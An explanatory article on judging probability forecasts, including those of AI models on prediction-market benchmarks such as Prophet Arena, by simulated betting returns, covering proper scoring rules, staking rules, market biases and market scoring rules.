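# Simulated betting returns as a measure of forecast quality, and the effect of risk-aversion utilities

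## How a forecast becomes a simulated bet

A simulated betting return is the profit or loss that a set of probability forecasts would have made if someone had bet on them at market prices. A researcher takes forecasts made before the events, compares them with the market prices at the time, uses the differences to choose bets, and calculates the profit or loss from the outcomes. Economists have judged forecasters by their returns since at least the 1930s, and sports statisticians since at least the 1990s. More recently, people who test AI systems have begun to do the same, mostly with prices from two large prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. Simulated returns often conflict with ordinary accuracy scores, so a forecaster can do well on one and badly on the other. Much of the conflict comes from the rule that turns a probability into a stake, which the forecaster usually has no say in.

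### Contracts and prices

On a prediction market, people trade contracts on yes-or-no questions, such as whether President Trump will officially meet Emmanuel Macron, an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025). A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No contract does the reverse. The paper introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores large language models on live Kalshi questions. Prophet Arena's betting rule is the main example below.

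Suppose the Yes contract costs 40 cents. Someone who gives the event a 40% chance expects to get 40 cents back on average, so they have no reason to trade. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that should buy, given that belief. This is why people usually read the price q as the market's probability for the event, called the implied probability.

Prices are easiest to read as probabilities when those for all the outcomes add up to exactly $1, and Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) assume this for most of their theory in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*. On real exchanges the prices usually add up to a little more, because of fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, so researchers rescale them. Bookmakers' odds need a bigger correction. In *A statistical development of fixed odds betting rules in soccer*, Milliner, White and Webber put the excess at about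 10% per match in British football and spread it proportionally over home win, draw and away win. They add that bookmakers set odds to make money, so treating the rescaled figure as the bookmaker's best guess is an assumption that may be wrong.

### Scoring a forecast without a market

The usual scores for a probability forecast p don't depend on prices. The Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. A forecast of 0.6 for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of −0.51.

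Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an event whose true probability p* is 0.6. Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both favour Yes, so both pick the right side 60% of the time. But Alice's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which is lower, and therefore better, than Bob's 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.

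The algebra behind this is short. For any forecast p, the expected Brier score is

(p − p*)² + p*(1 − p*).

The term p*(1 − p*) is the same for every forecaster because it comes from the event's own randomness. The term (p − p*)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero only when p = p*. Bob's expected score of 0.40 is the sum of the unavoidable 0.24 and 0.16 from his error. He gave zero probability to something that happens 40% of the time, so his expected log score is minus infinity, compared with −0.67 for Alice.

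The plain distance |p − o| is not a proper score, though it looks just as sensible. Under it, Alice's expected penalty is 0.48 and Bob's is 0.40, so Bob wins even though Alice knows the true probability, and she would do better by exaggerating her forecast. A betting return also grades forecasts, and it is not guaranteed to be proper.

### Measuring against the price

Yang and colleagues call the Brier score an absolute measure because it depends only on the forecast and the outcome. A betting return is relative, since it also depends on how the forecast compares with the market's implied probability at the time of the bet.

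One reason to compare a forecast with the market price is that questions differ in difficulty. By the formula above, a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance, so an average Brier score reflects the questions as much as the forecaster. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced a sports-heavy set of questions so that sports made up only a quarter, the market price's Brier score improved from 0.188 to 0.149 because the new mix was easier. Difficulty also changes over time, since a question can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled a few hours before the end. Comparing the forecast with the price on the same question at the same moment removes much of the effect of difficulty, provided the price is a decent guide to how predictable the event was.

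A relative measure also catches copying. Prophet Arena puts the current market price into the material that every model reads, so a model could simply repeat it and collect a respectable Brier score without knowing anything. The reverse case is more interesting: a forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still know something that the market has missed. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) — *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025)

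 is a case in point. None of its models alone managed a lower Brier score than Polymarket, so the researchers placed hypothetical bets to find out whether the forecasts held information that the price lacked.

The simplest measure of a forecaster relative to the market is the score gap, which subtracts the market's score from the forecaster's and requires no simulated bets. Since the forecaster can't change the market's score, the gap is proper whenever the underlying scoring rule is. *Foresight Arena* (2026), another benchmark for AI agents, uses a similar approach. It measures each agent against the market's mid-price at the forecast deadline, and no agent trades.

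### One market, from forecast to payout

Take the Macron market and suppose that a model forecasts 0.55. Under Prophet Arena's rule the simulation then runs like this:

1. Record the prices at the time of the forecast. Say Yes costs 40 cents and No costs 60 cents.
2. Choose a side by dividing the forecast by the price. For Yes that gives 0.55/0.40 = 1.375, and for No it gives 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. Yes has the larger ratio, so the simulation buys Yes.
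3. Stake $1, as in every other market.
4. Assume that the whole dollar buys at 40 cents, which makes 2.5 contracts.
5. Wait for the outcome. If the meeting happens, the payout is $2.50, and if it doesn't, the payout is nothing.
6. Average the payouts over all markets.

Yang and colleagues call the final figure the Average Return. It is a payout per dollar with the stake included, so 1 is break-even.

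The ratio is the expected payout per dollar if the model's forecast is right. When the two prices add up to $1, the ratio is larger for Yes than for No exactly when p is above q. The forecast of 0.55 only determines which side to bet on, and the bet's average return then depends on the true probability, p*. If p* = 0.45, the $1 stake returns 0.45 × $2.50, or about $1.13, on average.

### Who made the choices

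The model supplied one number. Whoever ran the simulation supplied the rest, and other researchers have made different choices at every step.

A simulated bet should use a market price from the same time as the forecast. A price from a few hours later may reflect news the forecaster never had, while an earlier one lets the forecaster bet against an outdated price. Prophet Arena takes both from one snapshot and excludes forecasts made within three hours of resolution, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning. The bets also depend on whether the forecaster sees the price. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested Google's Gemini with and without it. When Gemini saw the price, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market and, where the two had clearly differed, almost always stayed on the same side. Showing the price would therefore leave the bets mostly the same in a simulation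 that stakes $1 on each, but make them much smaller in one that sizes stakes by disagreement.

Prophet Arena bets in every market, even when the forecast implies a loss on both sides. Suppose Yes costs 55 cents, No costs 48 cents, and the forecast probability of Yes is 0.54. The ratio of probability to price is 0.98 for Yes and 0.96 for No, so either bet has an expected loss under the forecast, but the rule still buys Yes. Milliner and colleagues describe the standard approach in sports research, which is to bet only when the ratio of model probability to bookmaker probability exceeds some threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and they tuned theirs on 194 matches from October 2007, where the resulting rule placed 29 bets on away wins and made a 67% profit on the money staked. On 63 new matches, the same rule placed 13 bets and roughly broke even.

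Staking a dollar per market is different from staking a contract per market. At a price of 10 cents, a dollar buys ten contracts, so cheap long shots weigh much more heavily in a dollar-based average. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used one contract. Wunderlich (2022), in *Sports forecasting*, lists other options from the sports literature, including stakes that make every winning bet worth the same amount and stakes that follow the Kelly criterion, a formula for growing a bankroll. Yang and colleagues derive the flat dollar as the choice of a risk-neutral bettor, whose utility is one member of the constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) family.

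A simulated bet also needs a purchase price. The Prophet Arena snapshot includes the last trade price and the asking prices for Yes and No. The last trade price can differ from the asking prices because, in a quiet market, the last trade may be old. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used the current Polymarket price plus one cent to approximate fees and slippage.

A simulated bet's return depends on whether the trader sells before the event resolves or holds to settlement. *ForecastGym* computed both returns for the same trades. Over 231 trades based on forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, selling at the next scored moment returned −13.8 cents per dollar, with a 95% interval from −23.4 to −2.5. Holding to settlement returned −5.7 cents, with an interval from −28.7 to 19.1, so only the early sales showed a loss distinguishable from zero.

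Prophet Arena averages its accuracy scores and its betting returns differently. It groups markets into events. For example, "Who will win the NBA championship?" is one event with a separate market for each team. Prophet Arena averages the Brier score within each event first, so every event counts equally. Average Return, as Yang and colleagues define it, is an average over markets, so an event with thirty markets counts thirty times as much as an event with one. Their data contained 72,136 markets in 1,367 events. A model's accuracy rank and return rank can differ partly because the two averages weight events differently.

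*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) tested the combined effect of such choices by holding the forecaster fixed and varying the trading rules. Explicit rules for selecting bets, sizing them and limiting risk materially improved the results, though the sample was modest.

### Where the practice comes from

People judged forecasters by money long before online prediction markets existed. In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, Cowles (1932) examined 45 professional agencies that recommended stocks or predicted the market as a whole. According to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, sixteen financial services made about 7,500 recommendations between 1928 and mid-1932, and their average record trailed the average stock by 1.43% a year.

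Cowles also gave a poor verdict on William Peter Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor who had forecast the market for decades. Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, re-examined the same record, adjusted the returns for risk, and reached the opposite conclusion. Dimanid and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, point out that Rhea had published a similar objection in 1933, so the dispute over how to treat risk when scoring forecasts by profit is about as old as the method.

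Economists later studied how forecast accuracy relates to profit. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well on the usual error measures. They found only a very weak relationship between those measures and the profits that the forecasts would have earned. Wunderlich, however, cites a 2007 study of stock analysts that found a strong positive association between accurate earnings forecasts and profitable recommendations. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues more generally that evaluators should tie a forecast's score to the decisions people make with it, as meteorologists had already done.

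In sports, forecasters could simulate bets against bookmakers' odds. Dixon and Coles (1997) fitted a statistical model to English football results from 1992 to 1995, used it to simulate bets at the following season's odds, and reported a positive return. Many later papers have reported a betting return alongside an accuracy score. In *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, Wunderlich and Memmert (2020) argued that a model can make money, systematically or by luck, without being more accurate than the bookmaker. They recommend using returns to measure profitability, not accuracy.

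AI evaluation adopted the practice with the hypothetical one-contract bets and Prophet Arena's dollar bets of 2025, then moved on to real money. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gives models real capital to trade. This removes any doubt about whether the assumed prices were available, but the models must also manage a portfolio and time their trades, so their returns depend on trading skill as well as forecasting skill. Gu and colleagues also ran a month-long live pilot on Kalshi, though their main concern was theoretical. They showed that even with no fees and no gap between buying and selling prices, common betting rules can lose money for a forecaster who beats the market's Brier score and make money for one who doesn't.

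## Fixed stakes reward being on the right side of the price

A simulation that places the same bet in every market uses only one fact about each forecast, namely whether it is above or below the price. Take a stake of one contract, in a market where Yes costs q, No costs 1 − q and the true probability is p*. A forecaster with p above q buys Yes, pays q and receives $1 with probability p*. A forecaster with p below q buys No, pays 1 − q and receives $1 with probability 1 − p*. The expected profit is therefore

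- p* − q if p is above q
- q − p* if p is below q

The forecast affects profit only by determining which line applies. At a price of 50 cents, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same purchase and the same profit. The forecaster gains the market's error, the distance between q and p*, if the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability, and loses that amount otherwise.

### A worse forecast can earn more

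Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an event whose true probability is 0.6 and whose Yes contract costs 50 cents. One model forecasts 0.45 and another 0.9.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Purchase | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2625 | No | −10 cents |
| 0.90 | 0.3300 | Yes | +10 cents |
| 0.50 (the price) | 0.2500 | none | 0 |

The forecast of 0.9 is the least accurate of the three but the only one that makes money. Gu and colleagues use the same numbers for their profitable but inaccurate forecaster, as do Hubáček and Šír (2020) in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*. Hubáček and Šír add that this bettor expects to make 80% on each dollar but actually makes 20%. The bettor greatly overestimates the return but is right that the bet is profitable.

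The opposite failure, an accurate forecaster who loses money, can't happen in a single yes-or-no market with no trading costs, because if p is closer to p* than q is, p must lie on the same side of q as p* does. It can happen over several markets. Suppose Yes costs 50 cents in each of four markets. In the first, the true probability is 0.60 and the forecaster says 0.60. In the other three, the true probability is 0.55 and the forecaster says 0.49. The forecaster has a better average Brier score than the market, because the gain of 0.01 in the first market outweighs the 0.0011 given up in each of the others. But the bets lose money overall, because the first earns 10 cents on average and the other three lose 5 cents each.

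If an event has three or more outcomes and the rule bets only on the one where forecast and price differ most, a forecaster can beat the market's Brier score on that event and still lose money on average. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the forecaster gives 61% to an outcome that costs 10 cents and has a true probability of 5%, so buying one contract loses 5 cents on average. The forecaster still has the better Brier score because the market makes a larger error on another outcome, giving it 89% when its true probability is 10%.

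### Averaging over prices gives back the Brier score

A fixed-stake profit is nonetheless a proper score. Someone who believes the probability is p* can expect to earn at most |p* − q| from one contract, and reporting p* achieves that maximum. Any other report on the same side of the price does too, so the score isn't strictly proper. Fixed stakes merely fail to penalize exaggeration, whereas the plain distance |p − o| rewards it.

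This all-or-nothing score turns out to be the building block of the ordinary ones. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, define an elementary score for each threshold θ between 0 and 1. It is a penalty, and it takes one of three values:

- θ, if the forecast is above θ and the event doesn't happen
- 1 − θ, if the forecast is at or below θ and the event happens
- 0 otherwise

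Now set θ equal to the price. The first penalty is what a buyer of Yes loses when the event fails to happen, and the second is the profit that someone misses by not buying. So the elementary score is the regret of a bettor who can either buy Yes or stay out, compared with someone who knew the outcome. A bettor who must always take one side or the other has exactly twice that regret. Someone who knew the outcome would earn |o − q|, and the profit on one contract is therefore

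profit = |o − q| − 2 × (elementary score at θ = q).

Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of elementary scores, a result that Ehm and colleagues trace to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and Schervish in 1989. The Brier score is the case where every threshold gets the same weight. If the forecaster faces the same question at every price from 0 to $1, evenly spread, the elementary scores average to half the Brier score, and

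average profit = ½ − (p − o)².

In the example above, the forecaster at 0.45 would earn an average of 23.75 cents per contract across all prices, and the less accurate forecaster at 0.9 would earn 17 cents. The forecaster at 0.45 picks the wrong side only at prices between 45 and 60 cents, while the forecaster at 0.9 does so between 60 and 90 cents. The example's price of 50 cents happens to fall in the first range. If Yes had cost 75 cents, the forecaster at 0.45 would have gained 15 cents and the forecaster at 0.9 would have lost 15.

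*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends plotting each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold in a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster does better on every proper score and, in betting terms, would earn more at every price. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which thresholds get the most weight, as it did for two sets of solar-flare forecasts in the paper. A simulated bet in one market corresponds to a single point on the curve.

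Ehm and colleagues also prove that elementary scores are order-sensitive, meaning that moving a forecast further from the truth in the same direction never improves its expected score. When the true probability is 0.6, a forecast of 0.9 can't earn more on average than one of 0.7 at any price. Within one market, the forecast further from the truth can earn more on average only when the two forecasts lie on opposite sides of the truth, as 0.45 and 0.9 do.

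Even a large set of markets does not do the averaging by itself, because the formula needs prices unrelated to the event, and real prices tend to be close to the true probability. Suppose many events have a true probability of 0.6 and their prices are spread evenly between 50 and 70 cents. A forecaster who always says 0.45 buys No every time, one who always says 0.9 buys Yes every time, and both break even on average. Yet their Brier scores differ by 0.0675. Their returns would differ only if some prices were far from the true probability, which is rare in a good market.

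### A dollar buys more of a cheap contract

Prophet Arena stakes one dollar per market instead of one contract. A dollar buys 1/q Yes contracts or 1/(1 − q) No contracts, so the expected profit becomes

- p*/q − 1 if p is above q
- (1 − p*)/(1 − q) − 1 if p is below q

*The Impact of COVID-19 on Sports Betting Markets* (2021) uses the first line to check how well bookmakers price underdogs. For a one-dollar bet on the underdog in every game, it averages the true probability divided by the implied probability, minus 1. If bookmakers price underdogs efficiently, this average should be negative.

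The dollar stake is still a proper score, because the honest forecast picks the profitable side. However, the dollar stake changes how much each market counts. If a contract is priced 2 cents too low, a one-contract bet gains 2 cents on average, whatever the price. A one-dollar bet gains an average of 4% if the contract costs 50 cents and 40% if it costs 5 cents.

This can reverse a ranking. Consider two markets:

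1. Yes costs 5 cents and has a true probability of 7%.
2. Yes costs 60 cents and has a true probability of 66%.

Ann buys Yes in the first market and No in the second, so she is right only about the longshot. Ben does the reverse. With one contract per market, Ann loses 4 cents in total and Ben gains 4 cents. With one dollar per market, Ann gains 25 cents and Ben gains about 8. Ben bought No on the longshot at 95 cents, so his mistake loses only about 2 cents per dollar on average, while Ann's correct bet on Yes gains 40.

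The difference in expected profit between buying Yes and buying No is 2(p* − q) for a stake of one contract and (p* − q)/(q(1 − q)) for a stake of one dollar. One-dollar stakes therefore give a market at 5 cents about five times the weight of a market at 50 cents, and a market at 1 cent about 25 times the weight. Markets at 95 and 99 cents get the same weight as those at 5 and 1 cents, respectively, because their No contracts are equally cheap.

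These weights also correspond to a familiar score, the log score. If two forecasters face the same question at evenly spread prices and stake a dollar at each price, the average difference in their profits is exactly the difference in their log scores. Suppose one forecasts p, the other forecasts a higher p′, and the event happens. They buy different sides only at prices q between p and p′. At each such price, the second forecaster ends up 1/q dollars ahead, and integrating over the range gives log p′ − log p. The same argument works if the event doesn't happen. One-contract stakes therefore correspond to the Brier score and one-dollar stakes to the log score, which penalizes mistakes near 0 and 1 far more heavily.

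### Errors that differ from the market's

A forecaster with better information than the market can make money. Yang and colleagues analyse an ideal case, in which events with a forecast of p happen a fraction p of the time, whatever the market price q. The price then adds no information to the forecast, and the average profit per contract equals the average gap between forecast and price, |p − q|. Forecasters who are less accurate than the market have no such guarantee of profit, but some of them can still make money.

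Wunderlich and Memmert's explanation is that the bookmaker has to set a price for every outcome, while the bettor only has to find outcomes where the price is wrong, which doesn't require a precise estimate. They constructed a case, which they named the profitability paradox, where either of two forecasters can profit by betting at the other's prices. An example from Hubáček and Šír has the same structure. The true probability is 0.5, the market's estimate is 0.3 and the forecaster's is 0.7, so both are equally wrong. The forecaster buys Yes at 30 cents and makes 67% on average. If the forecaster sets the price instead, a bettor whose estimate is 0.3 buys No at 30 cents and also makes 67% on average.

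The relation between the market's error, m = q − p*, and the forecaster's error, e = p − p*, matters more here than their size. The forecaster buys Yes when e is greater than m. If the errors are always equal and opposite, the forecaster is always on the right side and earns as much as someone who knows every true probability. If the forecaster's errors are always in the same direction as the market's and twice as large, the forecaster is always on the wrong side. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the price is 45 cents, that forecaster says 0.40 and buys No, even though Yes is underpriced.

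For errors that average zero and follow a joint normal distribution, a standard formula gives the expected profit per contract:

0.80 × s_m × (s_m − ρ × s_e) / s_d

Here s_m and s_e are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the market's and the forecaster's errors, ρ is the correlation between those errors, and s_d is the standard deviation of the disagreement p − q. The profit is positive whenever ρ is less than s_m/s_e, so a forecaster with errors twice as large as the market's makes money only if the correlation is below 0.5. If the market and the forecaster both have typical errors of 5 percentage points, the profit is 2.8 cents per contract when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.9 cents when their correlation is 0.9.

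Wunderlich and Memmert found the same pattern by simulation. They generated true probabilities, a bettor's estimates and a bookmaker's odds, and controlled the size of the bettor's errors, the size of the bookmaker's errors and the correlation between the two. When bettor and bookmaker were equally accurate, returns were almost always positive. Returns fell as the correlation rose, and grew when both made larger errors, because bigger pricing mistakes leave more to win. All else equal, a more accurate bettor still earned more. They also examined real odds from tennis, football and American football, mainly to show that even randomly chosen bets can make a profit over a short run.

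Hubáček and Šír ran a similar simulation without a bookmaker's margin, with 10,000 rounds of 30 bets for each setting. In one group of settings, the bettor's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the true probabilities, and the bettor picked the winner about 70% of the time. Although this accuracy stayed the same, the return from fixed stakes fell from 3.1% to 0.5% to −5.5% as the correlation between the bettor's estimates and the bookmaker's rose from 0.85 to 0.90 to 0.95. For a better bettor, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true probabilities, the same rise only reduced the return from 13.4% to 11.9%.

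They then tried to train such a forecaster on real basketball games. A neural network predicted NBA results from basic player statistics, and the training rewarded it for accuracy and also for disagreeing with the bookmaker. A weight set the balance between the two goals. The researchers tested the network on 9,093 games from the 2006 to 2014 seasons, always training on earlier seasons only. They compared fixed stakes with stakes chosen to maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is expected profit divided by its standard deviation. These are the results for networks that didn't see the odds:

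| Weight on disagreement | Winners picked | Profit, fixed stakes | Profit, Sharpe-ratio stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | +0.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | +1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | +1.1% |
| 1 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

The bookmakers' favourites won about 69% of the time, so every version of the network picked winners less accurately than the market. Rewarding disagreement reduced the losses up to a point, even as accuracy fell, but only variable stakes made a profit. The bookmakers' margins were about 4.5% in the earlier seasons and 2.5% in the later ones, so the best fixed-stake result, a loss of 0.4%, suggests that the network's choices recovered most of the margin.

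The evidence for an actual profit is weaker than it looks. Hubáček and Šír report the 1.7% with a standard error of 0.14, but that figure comes from training the network ten times and betting on the same games each time. It measures variation in training, not luck in the games. A lower correlation with the bookmaker's estimates also didn't always bring better returns. With no reward for disagreement, a network that saw the odds lost 3.8%, while one that didn't lost 5.1%. The network that saw the odds had estimates closer to the bookmaker's, with a correlation of about 0.95 instead of 0.87, but it was also more accurate.

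Hubáček and Šír describe their method as a way to profit without an information advantage, but the thought experiment they use to support this claim relies on random prices. The true probability, the price and the forecast are three unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1. Four of the six possible orderings put the forecaster on the right side of the price, so a forecaster who knows nothing is on the right side two times out of three and makes about 17 cents per contract on average. Someone who always forecast 0.5 would average 25 cents. Both profit because, with random prices, a contract priced at 10 cents pays out as often as one priced at 90.

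In a market where contracts at each price q win a fraction q of the time, a forecaster who chooses sides using only the price and chance has an expected profit of exactly zero before costs. To make money, a forecast has to contain information that the price doesn't reflect. A forecast with large errors can still do so if those errors are independent of the market's.

### Prices that are wrong in a predictable way

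In some markets, contracts at a given price don't win at the rate the price implies. In the favourite-longshot bias, which Wunderlich calls presumably the best-studied inefficiency in sports betting, longshots cost too much and favourites too little. A forecaster can profit from this bias without knowing anything about the individual events.

Suppose contracts priced at 5 cents win only 3% of the time, and a forecaster gives all of them a probability of zero. Measured against the 3% win rate, the forecaster's squared error is 0.03² = 0.0009, more than twice the market's 0.02² = 0.0004. The forecaster's log score falls to minus infinity as soon as one of the contracts wins. But the simulation buys No at 95 cents every time and gains an average of 2 cents per contract. A forecaster who copied the price and subtracted a hundredth of a percentage point would earn the same 2 cents.

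Under dollar stakes, the same bias causes large losses for forecasters who buy the overpriced side. A forecaster who says 6% buys Yes at 5 cents and loses 40% of the stake on average, despite having the same squared error, 0.0009, as the forecaster who said zero. Cautious forecasters, who move every estimate a little towards 50%, buy Yes on nearly every longshot. In a market with this bias, their average payout per dollar can be very low even if their probabilities are only slightly off.

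The amount of bias depends on the market. Hubáček and Šír compared NBA odds with actual results and found the odds very close to the true frequencies, with no bias large enough to exploit after the bookmaker's margin. Individual bookmakers can be wrong even when bookmakers as a group are not. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes a strategy that took its probabilities from the bookmakers' published odds. Over five months in 2016, the researchers placed 265 real bets and made $957.50, a return of 8.5%. Including earlier paper bets, they made 6.2% on 672 bets. The bookmakers then began to limit the researchers' stakes, in one case to about $24.

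A price can also differ from the probability when nobody has made an obvious mistake, because it depends on how much money each trader has and how much risk each will take. Suppose every trader maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth w who believes the probability is b then wants w(b − q)/(q(1 − q)) Yes contracts at price q, where a negative number means No contracts. The market clears when these demands sum to zero, so the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If traders with $900 between them believe 50% and an expert with $100 believes 90%, the price is 54 cents. The expert may be right, but with only $100 and an aversion to risk, they won't buy enough contracts to move the price further.

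Traders who don't mind risk but have limited budgets produce a different price. Each spends everything on the side they think is underpriced, and the market clears when the price equals the share of all money held by traders whose belief is above it. If beliefs are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, with equal money behind each, the price is about 83 cents, although the average belief is 90%. The No contract then costs about 17 cents when traders on average give it a 10% chance, so this market has a favourite-longshot bias even though the traders are right on average.

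Risk aversion can have a similar effect when traders have a stake in the event outside the market. A farmer might pay 12 cents for a contract that pays $1 in a drought, while correctly believing that a drought has a 10% chance, because the dollar would arrive when the farmer most needs it. Whoever sells the farmer that contract earns 2 cents on average. In a simulation, those 2 cents would look like a return to forecasting skill, when they are a payment for taking on the farmer's risk.

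### Profit as the purpose of a forecast

Wunderlich and Memmert treat the gap between profit and accuracy as a reason not to judge accuracy by returns, whereas Leitch and Tanner, using evidence from interest-rate forecasts, took it as a sign that the usual error measures were flawed. They argue that, if their results are robust, the problem also affects how economists build forecasting models, since the standard fitting method minimises squared error.

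Wunderlich describes similar results from other markets. Boothe and Glassman concluded in 1987 that the most accurate exchange-rate models were not always the most profitable, and Fuertes and colleagues found in 2015 that better statistical forecasts of stock-market volatility didn't translate directly into economic value. The fixed-stake formula gives one reason to expect this. If a trader only buys or sells a set amount, profit depends on the direction of the forecast, while squared error measures how far the forecast was from the outcome.

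For that trader, Leitch and Tanner are right. In Yang and colleagues' example, anyone making one fixed-stake bet at 50 cents should prefer the forecast of 0.9 to the forecast of 0.45, and the Brier score ranks the two in the wrong order for this purpose. This fits the view in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* that a score should reflect the decision at hand.

But different users make different decisions. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) treats each elementary score as the economic loss of a user who acts when the forecast passes a certain threshold. For an organiser who cancels an outdoor event when the chance of a storm exceeds 75%, a forecast of 90% is the harmful one if the true chance is 60%, because it leads to an unjustified cancellation. A profit at a market price of 50 cents is of little use to this organiser.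 The Brier score averages over all thresholds, so it suits someone who doesn't know who will use the forecast or for what.

Fixed stakes give the same reward for forecasts of 0.51 and 0.9 when both are above the price, but a trader who can choose how much to bet would stake very different amounts on them. If the true probability is 0.6, the forecast of 0.9 is dangerous for that trader because it picks the right side but calls for far too large a bet.

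## Stakes sized by disagreement, and when profit follows accuracy

A bettor who chooses the size of a bet has to know when to stop buying. If each purchase raises the price, the bettor can buy until the price reaches their own probability. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a market built on this idea, in which a trader's profit is exactly the score gap.

### Market scoring rules

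Most exchanges match buyers with sellers. Hanson's market instead has an automated market maker that always displays a current probability, and anyone can replace that probability with their own. After the event, the market maker pays the trader the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. If the difference is negative, the trader pays the market maker. Hanson calls this a market scoring rule. With the Brier score, where lower is better, a trader who moves the probability from q to p receives

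(q − o)² − (p − o)²

dollars, which is the score gap for that market.

Suppose the market on whether Trump will meet Macron stands at 40% and a trader moves it to 55%. If the meeting happens, the trader gains 0.60² − 0.45², or 15.75 cents. If it doesn't, the trader loses 14.25 cents. Someone who bought 0.3 of a Yes contract for 14.25 cents would gain or lose the same amounts. The average price is 47.5 cents per contract, halfway between 40 and 55, because the price rises steadily as the trader buys.

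Each tiny purchase is a fair bet at the current price, so buying is worthwhile until the price rises to the trader's belief. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows formally that a trader whose belief differs from the price can expect a profit, which is largest when the trader moves the price all the way to that belief. The trader can't change the old score, and so has the same reason to be honest as under an ordinary proper scoring rule. Savage showed in 1971 that answering a single yes-or-no question under a proper scoring rule is equivalent to choosing how much to buy from a rising schedule of prices. Hanson extended the result to any number of outcomes.

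Chen and Pennock (2007) add in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that the incentive for honesty holds "myopically", meaning for a trader who considers only the present trade. A trader who plans to trade again might first push the price the wrong way, hoping that others follow, and then profit by correcting it.

A sponsor has to fund the market maker, but the possible loss is limited. Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so all the payments cancel except those based on the starting and final prices. In a yes-or-no market that starts at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most 25 cents with the Brier version above and 69 cents with the log score. Sponsors who want a deeper market multiply all the payments, and their maximum loss, by a constant.

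As Chen and Pennock explain, the easiest way to run such a market is with a cost function, which gives the total amount that traders have paid for the contracts they hold. A new trade costs the difference between the function's values after and before it. In a log-score market scaled up by 100 and starting at 50 cents, a trader who buys 100 Yes contracts pays $62 and leaves the price at 73 cents. The same contracts would have cost $50 at the starting price. The extra $12 is the price impact, which is central to the relation between profit and accuracy.

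### The proper bet

On Kalshi and Polymarket, users trade against one another's orders rather than through a market scoring rule. Most simulations assume that the whole stake goes through at the posted price. Since purchases don't move the price in these simulations, a bettor can't keep buying until the price reaches the forecast, and the simulation needs another rule for when to stop.

Gu and colleagues propose buying the number of contracts that Hanson's market maker would have sold to move the price from q to the forecast p. They call this the proper bet. With the Brier score, it is 2(p − q) Yes contracts, where a negative number means No contracts. With the log score, it is the log odds of the forecast minus the log odds of the price, or log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)).

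They then prove that, for any proper scoring rule and any market,

expected profit = score gap + Bregman divergence − liquidity loss.

The Bregman divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price. For the Brier score, it is (p − q)². The liquidity loss is the extra money the bettor pays because the price rises during the purchase.

In the Macron market, the proper bet is again 0.3 of a Yes contract. At a fixed price of 40 cents per contract, it costs 12 cents, so the bettor gains 18 cents if the meeting happens and loses 12 cents if it doesn't. Both results are 2.25 cents better than in Hanson's market, and this difference equals the divergence, (0.55 − 0.40)². In Hanson's market, the bettor's liquidity loss is also 2.25 cents, so it cancels the divergence and the profit equals the score gap.

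The divergence is never negative. If it is at least as large as the liquidity loss, anyone whose forecast has a better expected score than the price makes money on average. Gu and colleagues call this property robust profitability, because it holds whatever the true probability is.

The proof takes only a few lines. Every proper score comes from a convex curve G, where G(p) is the score that a forecaster expects when p is correct. (For the Brier score with its sign flipped, so that higher is better, G(p) = −p(1 − p).) The score for outcome o is the height, at o, of the straight line that touches the curve at p:

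S(p, o) = G(p) + G′(p)(o − p).

1. Subtract the market's score from the forecaster's. The gap is G(p) − G(q) + G′(p)(o − p) − G′(q)(o − q).
2. Replace o − p with (o − q) + (q − p) and collect terms. The gap becomes [G′(p) − G′(q)](o − q) − [G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)(q − p)].
3. The part before the minus sign is the profit on G′(p) − G′(q) contracts bought at price q. The last bracket is the Bregman divergence, the height of the curve at q above the line that touches it at p. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so this is at least zero.
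4. Move the divergence to the other side. Profit equals score gap plus divergence, before any liquidity loss.

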